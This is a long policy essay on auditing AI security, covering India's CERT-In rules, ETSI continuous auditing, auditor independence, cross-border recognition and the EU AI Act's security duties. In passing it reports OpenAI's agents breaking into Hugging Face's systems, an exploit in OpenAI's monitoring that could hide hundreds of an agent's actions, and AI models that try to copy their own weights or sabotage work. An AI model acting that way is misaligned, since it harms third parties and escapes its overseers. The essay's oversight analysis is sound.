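CERT-In's guidelines of November 2026 apply to ordinary users of AI, such as the bank, as well as to developers. They are legally binding only on the auditors CERT-In has approved, according to Mint's *Centre issues transparency, safety guidelines for AI*. The Legal 500 lists nine domains for an audit:

- who governs the system and answers for its results
- data, including its quality, its privacy and how the organisation handles it from collection to deletion
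- risks from the model itself
- fairness, bias and other ethical questions
- how well people can understand the system and explain its decisions
- resistance to attack
- monitoring for drift, a gradual change in how the model performs
- supervision by people
- assurance from suppliers and other outside parties

Most of these domains go beyond security in the usual sense. The Quint pointed out that auditing fairness and explainability requires statisticians and specialists in the relevant business, not only penetration testers. An auditor should also report on each domain separately, so that good paperwork in eight of them doesn't hide weak security in the ninth.

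The required check depends on the system's risk tier:

| Tier | Check |
|---|---|
| Low | Self-assessment or basic internal review |
| Moderate | More formal documentation and an independent audit at least once a year |
| High | Comprehensive risk and impact assessment, independent audit and security testing |
| Critical | Independent audit, continuous monitoring and a red-team exercise every year |

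Approved firms must carry out the independent audits, and The Quint reports that these take place every six months where the risk warrants it. The Quint says low-risk systems need to cover only governance and security, but Aryan (2026), in *Cert-In calls for AI security audits, six-hour incident reporting by firms*, says all nine domains apply at every risk tier.

An organisation needs a new audit within three months if auditors find two or more critical problems or give an unsatisfactory opinion, according to Hindustan Times. A single flaw that lets any customer empty other people's accounts through a bank's AI agent would count as one critical problem, so it would trigger a new audit only if the auditors also gave an unsatisfactory opinion. Auditors would also have to decide whether the same wrong setting on ten servers counts as one problem or ten.

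CERT-In also requires organisations to keep an AI bill of materials, which records the models, datasets, prompts, tools and software in each live system. An auditor can compare this record with what is running. The Indian Express reports that training data, configurations, prompts and later changes must be traceable and independently verifiable, and that logs need synchronised timestamps. If the clocks on the mail server and the payment system differ by ten minutes, an investigator may not be able to tell whether the agent read a malicious email before or after it changed a payment.

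The organisation has to keep its logs for at least 180 days, but an auditor who comes once a year may find no logs from the first 185 days, and so could not confirm that a control operated for the whole year. International criteria should require organisations to keep logs until an auditor has examined the period they cover.

### When results expire

An audit describes a system at a particular time, and AI systems change often. The bank might give its agent a new tool, or its vendor might replace the model. Either change could open a route for prompt injection that did not exist during the test. The claim about encrypted weights may no longer hold even if the model stays the same, for instance when the developer starts using another data centre. Brundage and colleagues warn that some conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

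According to Aryan, CERT-In's 2025 rules require an independent audit after every major change to an organisation's infrastructure or applications. A developer that made a major change every two weeks and commissioned a full AAL-1 audit each time would pay at least $7.8 million a year. It would also often have a new version ready before the auditor had finished the previous one.

Brundage and colleagues would instead match the timing of each check to how fast its subject changes. Auditors would examine governance and security culture once or twice a year, and review training runs, releases and incidents as they happen. Software would monitor configurations and API behaviour continuously. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and would lapse or drop to a lower status after a material change. There is no agreed definition of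 a material change yet. For encrypted weights, a sensible list of material changes would include any new storage location and any change to who can use the keys or alter the approval rule.

ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), also known as TS 104 008, describes how to automate much of this. The method keeps the main steps of a traditional audit but runs them in a loop:

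1. The company collects the requirements that apply to the system.
2. It turns each requirement into something a machine can measure, with a unit, a threshold and a frequency.
3. Software gathers evidence from sources such as logs, configuration files and encryption certificates.
4. The software compares the results with the thresholds and identifies any failures.
5. It updates the system's conformity status, and the next round shows whether a correction worked.

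For the encryption claim, one measurement could be the number of unencrypted stored copies, checked every hour. Another could be the number of key exports with fewer than two approvers. If either number rose above zero, the company would lose its conforming status or have it adjusted. The loop also runs whenever the company deploys a new model, and can run after events such as a security anomaly.

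The company can use the results for a self-assessment, give them to an outside assessor or use them to obtain certification. For certification, a certification body could receive the evidence continuously and maintain what ETSI calls a "living certificate". A company that builds on someone else's model can also include the supplier's results in its own assessment. The bank can't inspect its vendor's key service, but its software could check every day whether the vendor's status was still valid.

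The main weakness is that the company under audit controls much of the process. It defines the scope, takes the lead in turning requirements into measurements, and supplies the evidence. ETSI allows an outside auditor either to verify the scope and measurements or just to accept them formally. A count of unencrypted copies will stay at zero if the software checks only the copies in the official inventory, or if it stops working and nobody treats missing data as a failure.

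An auditor can test the monitoring as well as the encryption. For example, the auditor could place an unencrypted dummy file, labelled as model weights, on a randomly chosen server. If the hourly check doesn't report the file, its earlier reports of zero unencrypted files are much weaker evidence. Some checks will still need a person. Software can confirm that a request has two approvals, but an interview is more likely to reveal that the second approver never reads the requests.

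Automated checks also depend on an auditor who knows the system well enough to question an odd result. Under CERT-In's 2025 rules, contracts for auditing critical or widely used applications should last two to three years so that audits can continue at set intervals, according to Mondaq's *The New CERT-In Audit Guidelines*.

### Could the audit itself leak secrets?

A developer can reasonably object that every auditor with deep access is another person whom a spy could bribe or whose laptop a thief could steal. An auditor who works for several developers might also carry one company's methods to another, even unintentionally. These risks grow with the assurance level because auditors see more at higher levels.

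Auditors can, however, check many security claims without seeing the material being protected. They can confirm that a model's weights are encrypted by examining settings and logs and testing with a dummy file. A red team can try to steal a decoy of the same size as the weights. The access agreement should start with the least revealing evidence that could settle each claim, and allow more only if that evidence proves inadequate.

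When an auditor needs sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues suggest safeguards that companies already use in mergers and other confidential work. The auditor can work on the company's premises or on a monitored device. The company can show the most sensitive material to only a few members of the team, or divide the work so that no auditor sees every part. Confidentiality agreements, legal liability and professional penalties help deter leaks, but a lawsuit cannot undo the theft of a model.

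Confidential computing could let an auditor test a model without seeing its weights or showing the company the tests. The company would put the model, and the auditor the tests, in an isolated area of a machine, and the auditor would get the results. OpenMined, a non-profit, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on NVIDIA H100 chips, using software called PySyft. So far the trials have covered only small systems that aren't in production. Because there are physical attacks on this kind of hardware, the machine would also have to be somewhere that neither side could tamper with it.

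These safeguards reduce the risk of a leak but don't remove it. Refusing deep access also carries risk, since intruders can already exploit weaknesses that the company hasn't found. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier AI companies have had research-related intellectual property stolen. The case for auditing encryption claims is strong because the auditor can check so much without seeing the weights. The case is weaker for an audit that requires full access to a model's internals, and a developer could reasonably insist on hosting that work on its own premises.

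The evidence needs protection as well. An audit report that identifies a server with an unencrypted backup would be very useful to a thief until someone fixes the problem. Continuous auditing also accumulates a lot of material, and ETSI lists users' inputs and the system's outputs among the sources. For the bank, that could mean a second store of customers' emails and account details. ETSI requires encryption and restricted access for stored results. The access agreement should also set a deadline for the auditor to delete each copy, and the auditor should have to show that it was deleted.

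## Who checks the auditors, and would other countries accept their findings?

An auditor can gather good evidence, guard it carefully and still write a misleading report. In most industries the company under audit chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who writes a harsh report may lose next year's contract, while one who is lenient faces no consequences unless somebody finds out.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an auditor earns $1 million a year from a developer and thinks an honest, harsh report has a 40% chance of ending the relationship. The expected cost of that report is $400,000. If a lenient report has a 5% chance of being exposed, and exposure would cost the auditor $2 million in penalties and lost clients, its expected cost is only $100,000. The lenient report costs more only if the chance of exposure is above 20%. In security that chance is probably low, because a weak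 control may go for years before a capable attacker tries to get past it.

### Does it matter who pays?

Some of the best evidence comes from Gujarat, India, where factories hired private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment there. Under the usual system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

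The changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much the payment mattered by itself. Repeating a months-long attack on a developer's weight store would also be much harder than taking a second measurement at a chimney. The pooled fee and the assignment of auditors would be easier to apply to AI. Developers could pay into a fund that an independent body would use to appoint their auditors.

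Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. They would also require auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and standardise the terms of engagement so that a company can't shop around for a friendly auditor. They propose cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between AI companies and audit firms. Disclosure is easy, but it leaves readers to guess how far a conflict affected the report. An auditor who hopes to join the developer next year has a reason to please it, and a cooling-off period removes that reason.

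Some AI evaluators refuse payment. METR is funded by donations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, although AI companies give it access and tokens that it also uses for its own research. METR still can't study an unreleased model unless the developer grants it access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, said in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* that without standards, companies control the access evaluators depend on, which gives the companies leverage over the reports.

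METR acknowledges that some of its staff also have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw.

METR's conduct is evidence to the contrary. In November 2026, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, METR reported that the company's public risk report understated how fast its AI development was accelerating. But the pressure may be subtler than a threat to withdraw access. METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The Indian Express, the two groups said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in had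 shaped their drafting and redactions.

### Clean reports on bad security

In 2011 an intruder broke into the Dutch company DigiNotar and issued false certificates, the digital documents that confirm a website's identity, for Google and other sites. The accounting firm PwC had certified DigiNotar against an ETSI standard. Investigators from the security firm Fox-IT found outdated software, no antivirus protection on the servers they examined, and a weak password that gave access to all the machines that issued certificates. These faults proved that the security was poor but not that PwC had skipped its work, because an honest audit that concentrated on written procedures could have missed them.

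Five years later Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, concluded that the Chinese company WoSign had backdated certificates to get round a ban on an outdated hash method. Mozilla stopped trusting new certificates from WoSign and stopped accepting audits by Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office, which had audited the company. No regulator was involved, but a certificate issuer has little reason to hire an auditor whose reports a major browser rejects.

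The best-known accusation from 2026 concerns SOC 2 reports, in which an accountant gives an opinion on a company's security controls. In March an anonymous writer accused Delve, a US start-up that sells compliance software, of giving customers fabricated evidence and steering them to auditors who approved reports drafted in advance. Delve denied the allegations and said that independent auditors issue the reports. The writer had no power to compel evidence. A company that receives a SOC 2 report from a supplier can still ask which evidence the auditor collected directly rather than through compliance software.

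### A supervisor for auditors

Accreditation is the usual check on certifiers. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) explains that in the EU, private bodies assess products, and a single national accreditation body, a non-profit public authority, assesses and monitors those private bodies. Jacobs and colleagues work for Germany's accreditation body. They note that scholars have criticised the use of private assessors who have contracts with the providers they assess, and accreditation doesn't end those contracts.

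Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors, with tiers and specialist endorsements. They would add an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the US Congress created in 2002 after the Enron accounting scandal. The PCAOB inspects the work of firms that audit listed companies. The AI version would be a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards.

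If a supervisor of this kind re-examined one audit in four and reliably recognised lenient ones, the chance of exposure in the invented example would be at least 25%, which is high enough to make honesty the better choice for the auditor.

The supervisor also needs protection from the firms it supervises. KPMG obtained confidential information from people with connections to the PCAOB about which of its audits the board planned to inspect, and staff revised some of the files beforehand. KPMG admitted the facts and paid a $50 million penalty in 2019, which also covered cheating on training exams. An AI supervisor would therefore have to keep secret which audits it plans to inspect and apply cooling-off periods to its staff.

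### Who controls the reports today?

No supervisor of this kind oversees the evaluators now working inside AI companies. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI executives signed in September 2026, includes independent evaluation but doesn't specify how it should work. Each company has therefore negotiated its own terms. CERT-In's audits have a government list of approved auditors behind them:

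| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessors | Who may redact or delay a report | Is information security in scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Anthropic | Anthropic may require narrow redactions but has no veto | Not named; could come up through incidents |
| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI | OpenAI may request redactions and gets time before publication | Not named; the focus is alignment and monitoring |
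| CERT-In's approved auditors | The audited organisation, from CERT-In's list | No rule reported | Yes |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted information. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers need the company's approval to publish.

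Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had pledged in September that embedded evaluators would verify safety commitments, report incidents and help assess alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Those commitments could include promises about security, but the pledge doesn't mention protecting model weights. The team's size is another limit. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued that six people would spend most of their capacity keeping up with the documents, which seems likely if they also have to design their own tests.

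A right to redact can matter a great deal even without a veto. METR produced its November report on the pace of development under a separate arrangement. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote of it, "We redacted a lot", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said Anthropic did it because details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

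On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Apollo's terms, which let OpenAI ask for redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

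Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out different conditions. Transluce accepts no payment. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce embeds, receives the report before publication and can block results about models used only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the full report. Transluce will also publish a list of the access it requested and the requests OpenAI refused, so readers can see some of what the assessors could not examine.

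OpenAI's rules for assessors also include disclosure periods. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that the company wants time to fix the problems assessors find before the findings are published. A delay is reasonable when a report describes a weakness attackers could use, but it needs a fixed maximum so that a slow repair can't postpone the report indefinitely.

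Critics focused on assessors' access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages and that OpenAI pre-approves whom they may interview. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI can set different terms for each assessor. Mother Jones disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

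ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the subjects as training runs, covert behaviour, monitoring and OpenAI's own alignment tests, so a bank could read all four reports without learning who can decrypt the weights.

An earlier pilot came closer to a security test. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood spent three weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found an exploit that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. The public got a summary of the 61-page report that OpenAI received. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, and they had not verified OpenAI's fixes.

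METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* sets a better example by stating briefly that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. International criteria could require such a statement in every public report and let the auditor refuse to sign it.

CERT-In's guidelines focus on security and let the state decide who is qualified to audit. Organisations still pick their own auditor from the state's list, so auditors still have a commercial incentive to please their clients. Hindustan Times pointed out that the guidelines don't state their legal basis, a starting date or a penalty. They apply to foreign companies that offer AI services to Indian users, which raises the question of whether an audit done in another country would count.

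### From accreditor to certifier to certificate

Suppose a Canadian developer wants a German bank to accept its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. A Canadian certifier has audited the developer, and Canada's accreditation body has checked the certifier. The German accreditation body may know nothing about that certifier, but it can rely on a mutual recognition arrangement. Its members periodically inspect one another and agree to treat each other's accreditations as equivalent. The bank therefore doesn't need a German firm to repeat the audit.

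ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets extra requirements for certifiers that audit AI management systems, including what auditors need to know about AI and how much time an audit should take. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, which bars people who have advised a client from certifying that client for two years afterward. An accreditor can use ISO/IEC 42006 to reject a certifier whose staff don't understand machine learning.

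Even if everyone in this chain does their job, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is weak evidence that the weights are safe. The arrangement also binds accreditors but not their governments, so a German regulator could still ask for more.

### What Common Criteria members accept

The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement is a closer precedent for security testing. The Common Criteria, also published as ISO/IEC 15408, are a method for evaluating products such as firewalls and smart cards. The vendor states what its product protects and against which threats. A licensed laboratory examines the product, and a national body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. About 30 countries belong to the arrangement, and some accept certificates without issuing any.

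The method has seven Evaluation Assurance Levels, EAL1 to EAL7, which describe how deeply the laboratory investigates, much as the AI Assurance Levels do for developers. Testers also imitate stronger attackers at higher levels, from someone with basic means at EAL2 to someone highly capable at EAL6 and EAL7.

In 2014, members lowered the general limit for recognising each other's certificates from EAL4 to EAL2. They kept recognition up to EAL4 only for products evaluated against a collaborative protection profile, a set of requirements and tests that experts from several countries write for one type of product. A member that recognises a certificate accepts that the evaluation was competent but doesn't promise to buy the product. It can decline recognition when the product will protect classified information.

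Countries generally do not accept each other's certificates at the higher levels, partly because deeper evaluation depends more on the tester's judgement, so two good laboratories may reach different results. It also requires source code and design documents that a vendor may not want to send abroad. The best attack techniques may be secret, and governments use the most thoroughly tested products to protect their own secrets. A smaller group of European countries recognised certificates up to EAL7 for smart cards and some other hardware. They had laboratories with long experience of attacking those devices and a common way of rating the attacks.

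For AI, this suggests writing the shared test before agreeing on mutual recognition. It also suggests that recognition would be limited to lower levels of security. Countries might accept each other's findings that a developer can keep out criminals, but a developer worried about foreign intelligence services would probably need a national evaluation.

### Obstacles for AI

Different rules on cryptography make it harder even for allies to accept each other's audits. The Common Criteria don't cover the inherent strength of encryption algorithms, so each country applies its own list. China has national ciphers such as SM4. The German and French security agencies advise combining post-quantum methods with older ones, while the US NSA doesn't require this for national security systems. A key service that uses only post-quantum methods could therefore pass a US audit and fail a German one.

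Secrecy can leave auditors in different countries with different information, as happened with the unpublished encryption weaknesses in December. Export controls also limit what auditors can see. Under US rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export even within the United States, so a foreign auditor might need a government licence to read the design of a security system.

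Distrust between rivals is harder to overcome. China publishes the Common Criteria as a national standard but doesn't belong to the recognition arrangement, so China and the arrangement's members can use the same method without accepting each other's results. Given the accusations of distillation, an American developer would be very unlikely to give a Chinese auditor access to its key servers, and a Chinese developer would have similar fears about an American auditor.

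Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and probed its public systems in May. The probing included a failed attempt to reach internal data through an endpoint exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive. Someone who wanted secrets from several developers might find it easier to attack their shared auditor than to attack each developer separately.

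The shortage of qualified auditors is a strong argument for countries to recognize one another's audits. If five countries each required their own six-person team at each of ten developers, they would need 300 auditors, compared with 60 if they accepted one another's work. But AI companies and evaluators have discussed barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, according to The Indian Express. That would protect trade secrets but make the shortage worse.

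### Proposals for international certification

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. Each country would license and inspect its own developers, and the organisation would check whether that oversight met international standards. Members could restrict exports of specialised chips to uncertified countries and refuse imports whose supply chains used AI from those countries. The model borrows from international bodies for aviation, shipping and anti-money laundering.

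Because this keeps foreign inspectors out of laboratories, it would avoid some of the problems with secrets and export controls. But a country whose inspectorate looks sound on paper could still protect a favoured company, and outsiders would have trouble finding out. The countries with the strongest developers could also decline to join. Importing countries would then have to choose between enforcing the import ban and using the best models.

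A narrower approach would be for countries to agree on the conditions of an audit before they agree on a security test. Transluce plans to document its access at OpenAI using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for minimum operating conditions. More than 200 researchers have signed a letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Meeting terms like these would still not give an auditor the power to make a company grant access.

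In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that people are discussing verification and audits before the science can support them. Companies rarely make standardised claims about risk that anyone could clearly prove false, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control. An international certificate for that kind of safety could give official approval to guesswork. The objection is weaker for claims about encrypted weights, which an auditor can test directly.

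## Which AI security duties are law, and which are advice?

An auditor can test a developer's claim that it encrypts its weights, but few laws require the developer to allow an audit. The force of a security text depends on whether it creates a duty, how specific the duty is, whether an outsider checks compliance, and what the penalty is for breaking it. The wording is a poor guide to that force. The UK's voluntary code on AI security uses "shall" throughout, while the EU's AI Act, under which a company can be fined 3% of its turnover, requires only an "appropriate" level of security for many systems.

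### High-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) applies one of its two main security duties to high-risk AI systems, which it defines by their use. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as biometric identification, hiring and credit scoring. Annex I lists product laws, including those on medical devices and lifts. An AI system that is a safety component of one of those products is high-risk if the product needs an outside assessment.

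The duty is in Article 15(5), which the European Commission's *Article 15* page reproduces. A high-risk system must be resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial inputs, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. The draft standard prEN 18282 takes its five verbs, from "prevent" to "control", from Article 15(5).

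A regulator could use Article 15 against a company whose hiring software accepted training records from any recruiter's account without checking them. It would have a harder case against a company with a weak check, because the Act doesn't specify how many false records or how skilled an attacker the software must withstand.

Article 15 doesn't clearly cover the theft of model weights. Its main sentence concerns attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter a system's use, outputs or performance, and copying alone alters none of these. The provider's duty to guard against theft would rest on the words "confidentiality attacks", which apply only where appropriate. Nolte and colleagues, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), interpret robustness and cybersecurity as resilience against disruptions to performance, which theft usually doesn't affect.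 They also found shortcomings in the provisions. Article 15 is also unclear about an employee who misuses a valid login, since that person may not count as an unauthorised third party.

The bank's payment agent is probably not high-risk, because Annex III covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness but not systems that correct payment records. An EU bank would still have to secure the agent under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, a law on computer risks in finance that has applied since January 2025. The act also requires some banks to undergo penetration tests based on realistic threats at least every three years.

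### A postponement with a long tail

The high-risk duties are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because the standards and national authorities were not ready. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these duties would have started. Article 15 now applies from 2 December 2027 to Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in Annex I products. The Act's general application date of 2 August 2026 did not change, as FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows.

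Some systems will be exempt for longer. If a company lawfully sells one copy of its hiring software in November 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model after the deadline without meeting Article 15, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

This exemption spares companies from rebuilding products already on sale, but it could discourage security improvements. A company that redesigned its software to resist poisoning might bring the whole product under the Act, while a competitor that changed nothing would stay exempt. The regulation sets no test for when a design change becomes significant, which matters a lot for software that its provider retrains every month.

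The Omnibus also removed machinery from the products that must meet Article 15 directly. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028. It can exempt other products from particular AI Act requirements, including those on cybersecurity, where the product's own law protects people at least as well. It must specify which requirements by 2 August 2027.

### Which systems need an outside assessor?

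Most providers of Annex III systems will assess those systems themselves. Only the biometric systems on that list can require a notified body, an outside assessor that a national authority has designated. Even their providers can avoid one by applying harmonised standards in full. The maker of the hiring software would check its own defences against poisoning, write the technical documentation and sign the declaration of conformity.

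Products under Annex I follow the procedure in their own product law. Some of those laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards. Manufacturers of products containing high-risk AI can use that option only if they also apply harmonised standards, or specifications adopted by the European Commission, that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

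When a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model, however, the Commission's AI Office usually supervises it. If the system needs an outside assessment, the Commission entrusts the work to a notified body. The provider pays that body directly but doesn't select it, so the provider can't choose a lenient assessor.

### What a harmonised standard does in law

For a standard to become harmonised, the Commission asks the European standards bodies to write it, they draft and approve the text, and the Commission then decides whether to cite it in the Official Journal. After the citation, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

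The presumption shifts the burden of proof. If the hiring company followed a cited standard on cybersecurity, a regulator that doubted its defences would have to show why they were inadequate. If the company used its own methods, it would have to demonstrate that they met Article 15. The standard is voluntary, but most companies will probably prefer meeting a known set of requirements to arguing over what counts as "appropriate".

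Private bodies therefore have considerable influence over what the law means in practice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law, even though a private organisation writes it. If the final version of prEN 18282 let providers set their own pass marks, a provider could set a low one and still be presumed to comply until a regulator showed otherwise.

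The presumption of conformity covers only what the standard covers. Since prEN 18282 leaves out conventional infrastructure, following it would not create a presumption that the servers holding the model weights comply. EN 304 223 is a European Standard, but it is not harmonised for the AI Act, so following it gives no presumption of conformity with that Act. A provider could still offer conformity with EN 304 223 as evidence, and the regulator could decide how much it counts.

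### A shortcut through the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU also has a general security law for hardware and software, the Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/2847). It covers products that connect to a device or network, with exceptions for sectors such as medical devices. It is more explicit about encryption than Article 15, requiring manufacturers to protect the confidentiality of stored and transmitted data, for instance by encrypting it with state-of-the-art methods.

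The main duties of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act start on 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's duties for Annex III systems. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have already had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product. Breaching the main requirements can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

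A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements can count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act. The Omnibus copied this rule into the AI Act to make it easier to find. The manufacturer's declaration must show that the product provides the level of protection Article 15 requires, so a camera maker could not rely on encrypted storage and ignore adversarial images. The rule avoids a second assessment of the same defences. It is less useful for software that customers reach only through a website, because the Cyber Resilience Act generally does not cover such software.

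### General-purpose models and the word "adequate"

Article 55 of the AI Act covers the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. The provider must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, whether it offers the model by itself or inside a product, according to the European Commission's *Recital 114*. The accompanying explanation in *Recital 115*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, extends this protection across the model's life where appropriate and mentions theft and accidental leaks. Article 55 therefore concerns the protection of weights much more directly than Article 15 does.

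"Adequate" is no more precise than "appropriate", but a Code of Practice explains some of what it requires. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) page lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and DeepSeek are not on the list. Companies that don't sign still have to comply with Article 55 and must show in some other way that they do.

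The Code has less legal force than a harmonised standard because it creates no presumption of conformity. A signatory can still rely on it to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission and the member states' AI Board have confirmed that it is adequate for this purpose. If a signatory broke its commitments, the Commission would have to base a fine on the Act itself, with the broken commitment as evidence of an infringement.

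### The attackers in the Code

The Code does what Article 55 avoids and describes the attackers. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, each signatory sets a Security Goal that specifies whom its defences should stop. Two groups have to be in it:

- **Non-state outsiders:** a group comparable to ten experienced professionals, with several months, up to €1 million and established attack infrastructure, but no existing access to the company.
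- **Insiders:** employees, industrial spies who have infiltrated the company, and AI models that try to copy their own weights or sabotage the company's work.

The first description closely follows RAND's OC3, with euros in place of dollars. Together, the two groups put the minimum near SL3. The goal must also cover "other expected threat actors", so a signatory that expects an attack by a foreign intelligence service has to plan for one. But each signatory decides which attackers it expects, and a company that would find SL4 expensive has a reason to leave out the more capable ones.

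For unreleased weights, the measures are far more specific than anything in EN 304 223:

| Objective | Measure in the Code |
|---|---|
| Know where the weights are | A secure register of every device and location that stores them |
| Protect stored and moving copies | Encryption with at least 256-bit security, with keys on a Trusted Platform Module (a security chip in a computer) |
| Limit readable copies | Decryption only for legitimate use, and only into memory that loses its contents without power |
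| Protect weights in use | Confidential computing with attestation, as appropriate |
| Limit access | Explicit authorisation for people and software, which the company checks at least every six months |
| Slow down theft | Hardened interfaces, with limits on output for example |
| Deter insiders | Background checks, and periodic tests of staff integrity |

An auditor could check most of these directly. An unregistered backup would be a clear failure, and so would an employee permission that nobody had reviewed for a year.

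A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but must justify the change to the AI Office. Large developers may well need this flexibility for encryption keys. Many of them use a form of envelope encryption that keeps the master key in a central hardware security module rather than on a chip in each computer. That design can be safer, so it would be odd to fail a company for using it.

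The Code's security commitments don't apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. A thief would gain little from copying such a model when a better one is free, but the stolen copy might still reveal memorised training data or help an attacker find prompts that work against the company's newer models. Because open models keep improving, a developer's older models will become exempt over time.

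The Code lets signatories do much of their security review themselves. They commit to regular independent security reviews if their own expertise is inadequate, which they judge for themselves. They also commit to frequent red-teaming, as appropriate, but their own staff may do this. If there is an outside review, the signatory sends the AI Office any available report, subject to existing confidentiality duties.

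If someone steals the weights, the signatory has to send an initial report within five days of learning that its model was involved, even if nobody has used the stolen model yet. The deadline is two days if the model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

### What can the Commission inspect and fine?

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has only been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, a date given in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). For models already on the market when the duties began, enforcement starts in August 2027, according to AICEP's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

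Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, at any level of access that the company's own employees have. It can appoint independent experts to examine the model, after considering any contracts they had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before it has finished investigating.

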